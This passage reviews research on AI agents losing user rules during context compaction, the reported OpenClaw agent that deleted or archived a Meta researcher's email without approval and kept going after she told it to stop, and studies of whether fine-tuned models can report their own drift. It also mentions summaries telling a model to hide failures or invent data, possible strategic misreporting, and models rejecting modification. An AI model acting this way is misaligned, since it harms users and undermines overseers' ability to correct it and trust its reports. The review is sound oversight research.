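The loss can be larger in ordinary use. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examined records of coding agents at work for side constraints, the conditions users place on how an agent does a task. None of the summarizing methods it tested kept more than 28.6% of them. A constraint was more likely to survive if the user repeated it, stated it near the end of the conversation, or phrased it as a direct and strict order. Shorter conversations that stayed on one topic also lost fewer constraints.

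Developers could easily miss these losses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that standard tests of coding agents check whether the agent finished the task, and that summaries usually keep the information needed to finish it. Among 269 constraints from real user sessions, summaries most often dropped those about how the agent should work and what it should leave alone, and an agent can break either kind and still get a full score on these tests.

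*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do after they have lost a rule. In each test, an agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and then worked through a long series of harmless tasks. It then received a request it could fulfill only by breaking the rule. Chen used nine rules and seven models, and counted violations by checking the agents' actions, such as the address on an email.

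No model broke a rule while the full history was visible. After the history was summarized once, the agents broke the rule in 30% of runs. Agents that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so summarizing undid almost two-thirds of the rule's effect.

The effect depended on the kind of rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules particular to an organization, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write only in English. They rose by 6 points for widely shared safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Because of their training, models often refuse requests that would violate these norms, and compaction doesn't change the weights. An agent may therefore behave well even if the summary has dropped the rule, so the smaller rise doesn't show that summaries preserve safety norms better.

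It also mattered how the rule reached the agent. Chen delivered the organizational rules in four ways to three of the models:

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message, which the software kept | 0 points |
| Standing instruction from the user | 50 points |
| Entry in the agent's stored memory | 45 points |
| Output of a tool | 33 points |

Chen tested whether the missing rule caused the violations by editing the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. A long conversation without compaction also produced no violations, so length alone didn't cause them.

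Chen also had models act on summaries that other models had written. The figures show how often the agents broke an organizational rule, with 15 runs for each combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summarizer causes the failure and the agent doesn't. The summarizer's role is well supported, since every agent did much better with GLM's summaries. But the agent also matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule nearly three times as often as Claude, though the gap was smaller when another model wrote the summaries.

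The 30% figure may be too high for systems that allow longer summaries, because Chen set a tight word limit. When the limit was 300 words instead of 15, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. But two models that used the summarizer from LangMem, a software library for agent memory, broke the rules in 95% and 70% of runs.

### Keeping the rules word for word

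Chen tested a simple remedy in which the software stores each rule separately and reinserts it, unchanged, after every compaction. Violations fell to zero in all seven models. The rules took up about 47 tokens, a tiny part of a history long enough to need compaction. Keeping a rule among 15 others didn't weaken the effect.

Chen found no sign that fixing a rule in place made agents too cautious. Agents with a fixed rule completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was only part of the conversation.

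However, Chen's software was set up in advance to protect a specific sentence. In a real conversation, someone has to find the rules first, and users don't always state them as rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* suggests having a small model read the user's messages and keep a list of constraints. This greatly increased the number of constraints that survived summarization, though an agent may still break a rule that is in its context.

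### Copies of copies

If each summary is based on the previous one, losses build up like errors in a text that people copy by hand from one another's copies. Suppose that every rule has an 80% chance of surviving each round. The chance that it survives three rounds is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

so about half the rules are gone. More generally, if the chance of surviving one round is q, the chance of surviving n rounds is qⁿ:

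| Chance of surviving one round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

Zahn and Chana found that 46% of the constraints remained after three rounds, which corresponds to an average q of about 77%. The first summary kept 91% of the constraints, the second kept 68% of those, and the third kept 74% of what remained. In Chen's experiments, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

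Even a good summarizer will probably drop at least one rule when there are many. If it has a 95% chance of keeping each of 20 rules, independently, the chance that it keeps all 20 in a single round of summarization is about 36%.

A rule missing from one summary can't return in the next unless someone states it again or the summarizer goes back to the original conversation. If the summarizer went back every time, each rule would have an 80% chance of appearing in the third summary, instead of 51%, and a rule missing from the first summary might appear in the second. This is a strong reason to keep the original conversation and summarize from it each time.

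According to its current documentation, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, has a built-in summarizer that condenses the previous summary together with new messages. Older parts of the conversation stay in storage, but the software doesn't send them to the summarizer again. If a summary fails a quality check and can't be repaired, the software warns the user that older details or pending requests may be lost.

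The developer pays each time an agent rereads its full record, and the record eventually grows longer than any context window. A sensible compromise is to keep the rules word for word, since they are usually short, and store the rest where the agent can search it. Even if the agent never searches it, a person can use the raw record to find out what the agent was told.

### Summaries that contain rules nobody gave

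Summaries can also add instructions. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied handoff summaries, which an agent writes shortly before its history disappears so that it can continue working from them. Chu gave two small models made-up office and coding tasks, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, and checked each summary against its task's ledger.

A false restriction, such as a claim that publishing a report needed approval when it didn't, appeared in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's. False permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. In one case, a man approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval, but the summary recorded a conditional approval.

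Two copies of an AI model confirmed these errors. They read only summaries that a simpler program had flagged, so they may have missed some errors. One of the study's human readers checked 60 of the summaries, agreed with the copies 78% of the time, and found more errors than they did.

To test whether the false sentences mattered, Chu replaced them with neutral filler and reran the agent from the same point. False restrictions had no clear effect in the main planned test. The agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 of 148 with the edited one. The difference was somewhat larger in a later test, at 121 and 106 of 156 runs, but it came mostly from one model and a few tasks.

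False permissions were rarer but probably more harmful. Removing them cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. But Chu chose to combine those runs after seeing the results, and the drop in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, could be due to chance.

Many of the false restrictions seem to have begun as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the first set of tasks, the agent had connected the action with approval in its earlier reasoning, often by wondering whether it might need approval. The summary then presented the guess as a requirement. Something similar may have happened to the student who watched the Challenger coverage in her room and later remembered it as the moment she heard the news. In both cases the content had a real source that the memory no longer showed.

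A vague line in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval," may have encouraged the guessing. Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. False restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the first set of tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. The agents still asked for approval about as often when they needed it. But the new sentence would be risky in a workplace where some requirements aren't written down.

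Larger models can make related errors. Chu cites OpenAI's reports of summaries, written during training, that included instructions for the model to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

### An agent in a real inbox

In a February 2026 post that Willison quotes, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing control of an OpenClaw agent that was sorting her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete or archive, but "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction.

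Yue had to run to the computer to stop the agent, according to Goldman's *Fortune* article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026). Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it trashed or archived hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

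These accounts trace back to Yue's own posts, so compaction is her diagnosis, not an independent finding. She wasn't sure of the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

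Losing the first instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she sent several messages within a few minutes telling it to stop. Perhaps the agent didn't process them until it had finished what it was doing, but that is a guess.

Still, her diagnosis fits the experiments well. The instruction was about how to do the task and came from the user in conversation, where Chen found the largest effect. Her careful trial couldn't have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

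### How this differs from human memory

When people misremember an attitude, they tend to recall one between their old view and their present one. The students in the spanking experiments remembered having been less sure than they were, but they rarely forgot completely which side they had been on. An agent's rules, by contrast, mostly survive intact or vanish when its memory is summarized. A limit of seven retries, for example, doesn't usually become a limit of five. Only 1% of the constraints were partly retained after the second and third rounds of Zahn and Chana's test.

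The errors also differ in direction. A person remembers her past attitudes as closer to her current ones than they were, while an agent that has lost a rule falls back on what its training makes it likely to do, whatever the rule was. If a thousand users give a thousand copies of the same model different rules, the copies that lose them will tend to behave alike.

The order of events is also reversed. The woman in the Iraq example changed her mind and then misremembered her old opinion, which hid the change. The agent loses the memory first, and that loss causes the change. Suppose its instructions set a limit of seven retries, but it loses them and starts using its default of three. In the earlier notation, P is 7 and C is 3, so the actual change is −4. If someone asks what limit it used before and it assumes it was the default, R is also 3 and the perceived change is zero.

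An agent with a summarized memory might be better than people at recognizing what it no longer remembers. In the test with 2,000 facts, the model answered that it didn't have the information, while many people in the panel surveys confidently gave a wrong answer. But an agent can only answer "I don't know" if someone asks, and during a long unattended task there may be nobody to ask.

The closest parallel to the human bias would be a model that, after its values changed, summarized its old values as more like its new ones than they were. None of these compaction studies changed a model's values before asking it to summarize its earlier views, so they can't show whether new values distort the record of old ones.

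An experiment could test fairly directly whether a model's summaries shift its past attitudes toward its current ones. A researcher would take a model that tends to favor independence over security and save a conversation in which it argues for independence. She would then fine-tune one copy of the model to favor security and another on something unrelated to either value, and have the original and both copies summarize the conversation many times. If the first copy's summaries made the old position sound friendlier to security than the other two models' summaries did, the model would be misremembering its past attitudes much as people do. The second copy is needed in case any further training makes summaries less accurate.

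## Whether language models can report changes in their own dispositions

An agent that loses a rule when its context is compacted will judge the rule much as before if someone shows it again. Fine-tuning changes the model doing the judging, and may leave no record in the context. A developer can fine-tune a model and then give it the same conversation again, and nothing in the text will show that the model has changed.

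Training can affect what a model says about being changed. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes 30 versions of existing models, fine-tuned on statements about what the model is. Some of these versions rejected modifications more often than the originals did, although the researchers tested only their answers, not their actions. If a developer asks a fine-tuned model whether its training went well, the training may have influenced the answer.

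### Describing, recalling and forecasting

A model might be able to describe its present dispositions (how it tends to behave now), recall its earlier ones, or forecast how further training will change them. It could have one of these abilities without the others. Researchers who question a model before and after training may find a change by comparing its answers, even if the model could not have reported the change itself. Similarly, a person can detect a change in temperature by writing down the readings of a thermometer that keeps no record of them.

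Most of the evidence concerns how well a model describes its present dispositions (C in the notation used for people). It doesn't show what the model would give as its recalled answer (R) or its forecast (F).

### Models trained to be harmful, then retrained

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, questioned models at three stages. They started with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. Narrow training like this can make a model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then retrained the trivia copies on the same questions with correct answers, and the coding copies on coding tasks with secure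 code.

At each stage they gave the models 320 prompts that invited insults, stereotypes, dangerous advice and the like. They collected ten responses to each prompt and counted only the most harmful one. Separately, they asked the models to describe themselves on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil, honest or dishonest, and trusted or feared. The questions came in four formats:

- choosing one of two words
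- giving a number from 0 to 10
- rating how well a statement described the model, from 1 to 5
- answering an unrelated question after reading, for example, that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German

The models saw no examples of their own behavior. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Before any of this training, harmfulness was 0.07 or 0.08 and self-ratings were between 0.01 and 0.09.

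| Model and training data | Harmfulness after bad training | Self-rating after bad training | Harmfulness after retraining | Self-rating after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, trivia | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Mini, trivia | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Nano, trivia | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Full, code | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Mini, code | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Nano, code | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

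Across all 15 versions, including the three originals, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the more harmful versions generally rated themselves as worse. The two measures changed by almost the same amount in the full trivia model, where retraining lowered harmfulness by 0.62 and the self-rating by 0.63.

The smaller trivia models reported their changes much less accurately. Retraining lowered the mini version's harmfulness by only 0.08 but its self-rating by 0.41. For nano, the drops were 0.13 and 0.51. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the retraining had mostly worked. The two scales aren't comparable point for point, and a model that is harmful only occasionally could fairly call itself harmless overall. But a developer usually wants to know how badly a model can behave, and these self-ratings were a poor guide to that.

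The code-trained models gave weaker results throughout. Their bad training produced less harm on average than trivia training did (0.39 compared with 0.71), and their self-ratings didn't always change with their behavior. After retraining, the mini version was less harmful but didn't rate itself any better, while nano rated itself better but wasn't detectably less harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that the code training caused less misalignment to begin with. They also note that these models often replied with code or other irrelevant text.

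### What the self-ratings might be measuring

Vaugrante and colleagues warn that a model capable of strategic behavior might misreport its dispositions even if it can detect them. They also acknowledge that models may learn to describe themselves as misaligned without examining anything about themselves.

The trivia models may have an even simpler explanation, because they had learned to give wrong answers to short questions. The usual answer to "Are you honest or dishonest?" is "honest", so these models might answer "dishonest", which would happen to be true. Retraining on correct answers would restore "honest". This would fit the finding that the trivia models rated themselves worst when choosing between two words and least badly when giving a number, since a question with two options has one obvious wrong answer. It less easily explains the code models, whose self-ratings also rose.

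One check would be to ask the same models whether AI assistants in general are honest. If a trivia model called all of them dishonest, its self-rating would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

### Descriptions that would fit any AI assistant

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used this kind of comparison on models that nobody had made harmful. They tested nine models from six companies, three of them both with and without extra reasoning, on nine sets of behavioral tests. In one set, the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and a user then insists that another answer is right. The researchers measured how often the model gave in on questions from many school and university subjects, then asked it to predict its rate for each subject. A high correlation between the predicted and measured rates means that the model tended to predict higher rates for the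 subjects in which it gave in more often.

| What the predictor was given | Whose behavior it was asked about | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | Its own | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured behavior in other situations | Its own | 0.19 |
| The model's measured behavior in other situations | The model's (asked of an outside analyst) | 0.28 |
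| The exact test questions | Its own | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | 0.28 |

The correlation of 0.04 for plain self-report is partly due to denial. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, said it would give in 0% of the time on every subject, and the researchers scored a constant answer as zero correlation. When models only had to say in which of two situations they were more likely to do something, the correlation rose to 0.22. For harmful behaviors, models also gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points when they had only a description.

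The most important comparison for detecting drift is between the model and the outside analyst, another language model (Claude Sonnet 4) that read the same record. If the model had private knowledge of its dispositions, it should have been able to combine that with the record and beat the analyst. The record helped, but the model still did worse than the analyst, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

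The analyst might just have been a better reader. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had six of the models read one another's records as well as their own. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's. So someone who wants to know whether an agent has drifted seems to lose nothing by giving its logs to a different model. But these records covered the model's behavior in other situations, not at earlier times, so the experiment didn't test how well models read a history of change.

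A model's answer about itself seems to come mostly from a theory of how AI assistants behave. The models' answers about themselves fitted other models' behavior (0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27). Ross thought people also use theories to fill in attitudes they have forgotten, but people start from a present attitude that they know.

On some of the tests, self-knowledge could add little because models mostly find the same subjects hard, so a general theory predicts well which exam questions they will get wrong. But the models differed a lot in how they handled company rules under pressure, and their self-descriptions were weak there too. The three most capable models did not do detectably better than the smaller ones, although the study could have missed a modest improvement.

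### Large shifts and ordinary differences

These results are compatible with those from the retrained models. Suppose a model gives harmful advice on ten topics, at rates that average 5% before some bad training and 70% after it. If its estimate is 5% for all ten topics before the training and 70% for all ten after, its answers match the change in the average perfectly. But they don't show which topics are worst, so their correlation with the actual rates across topics would count as zero at both stages.

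Vaugrante and colleagues deliberately produced very large shifts and looked at overall levels, while Blandfort and Pawar looked at ordinary differences between situations. Value drift may be more like what Blandfort and Pawar studied, since a model that came to favor security over independence might be no more harmful overall. On present evidence, a model's self-report could help a developer notice that training has gone badly wrong, but a reassuring answer is weak evidence that no smaller changes have occurred.

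### Training a model to know itself

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models became much better at predicting their behavior, but the training changed how they behaved. Llama's behavior changed the most, and its self-descriptions after training partly reflected its old behavior.

This is the closest thing in these studies to an outdated memory. The model described its present behavior as too much like its past behavior, which is the opposite of the human tendency to remember the past as too much like the present. But the researchers had asked about its current behavior, so it wasn't recalling anything as past.

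In another version of the training, the researchers taught models to predict features of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved.

### Asking how training changed a model

In a few studies, researchers ask models about the change itself. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes. They measured whether each model had become safer or riskier than the model it was fine-tuned from on subjects such as weapons and fraud, then asked it which way it had changed.

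Without special training, models based on Qwen3-14B chose correctly among "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier" 12.9% of the time, and those based on Gemma3-12B did so 29.4% of the time. Random guessing would score 33.3%. The models may have scored lower than that partly because some replies didn't fit any of the three labels. The questions were also odd, such as "What is your current safety level shift for dangerous weapons or injury-related content?"

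The researchers then trained an add-on that helps a model answer such questions. With the best version, scores on new models rose to 72.6% and 60.6%, only modestly above the 64.6% and 53.7% that always giving the most common answer would have scored. A simple classifier that read the models' internal states scored 66.4% and 50.9%, though it did about as well as the add-on overall. The models therefore contain some information about how they changed, but they can't readily report it.

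Unaided models are also poor at reporting what they have learned from fine-tuning. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to have particular habits and found that Qwen3 models of three sizes named them less than 10% of the time. With an add-on, the largest model named 77% of its habits. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, built a similar add-on that made models very good at naming a hidden topic they had learned to bring up, but it was useless for getting them to summarize news stories they had learned, so it did not give them a general ability to report what they had learned.

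A correct report of a change could in principle reveal the old disposition. For example, a report that a model has become riskier implies that it used to be safer. But none of these studies included a question about what the model had valued before, and an add-on trained on hundreds of examples of measured changes is not much like a memory.

### Recall and forecasts remain untested

A brief search found no experiment that tests language models for direct counterparts of human recall bias or the end-of-history illusion. Such an experiment would ask a fine-tuned model what it valued before its training, or ask a model to predict how training will change its own values. The search may have missed existing experiments.

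A test of recall would work better with a model first trained to hold unusual values. Most models start out with values typical of AI assistants, which a fine-tuned model could guess from general knowledge. A developer could record the unusual values, train the model to hold different ones, and ask what it would have said before, with no transcript to consult. If it recalled the unusual values, that would be evidence of memory. If it gave answers close to its newest values, it would be making the same mistake as people who misremember their past attitudes as close to their current ones.

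Some related research predicts how training will change a language model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a model reads a dataset and predicts how another model, not itself, would change if trained on it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts side effects of training without asking the model. In one case its method predicted a rate of 23% for an unintended behavior, and the actual rate was 63%. The method underestimated the change, but this doesn't show what the model would have predicted.

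Forecasts of change would be easier to test fairly with models than with people. Ellenberg's objection arose because each person lives through only one of many possible futures, so a good forecast can look too cautious. A researcher can train a hundred copies of a model from the same starting point, with the examples in a different order each time, and compare the model's forecast with the full range of results. If the model also predicted how a different model would change, the researcher could see whether it predicted less change for itself. The students who were followed after college expected to improve more than they did. A model's forecasts might also be too optimistic, because it learned from human writing or because its training rewarded flattering descriptions of AI.

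A developer who has kept a model's old weights can investigate what the model used to value without waiting for these experiments, by running the earlier version and asking it the same questions as the new one. Researchers can't do this with people, since nobody can go back and interview the woman as she was when she answered the pollster in 2003. The earlier version's descriptions of itself may be as unreliable as any other model's, so it is better to compare what the two versions do.
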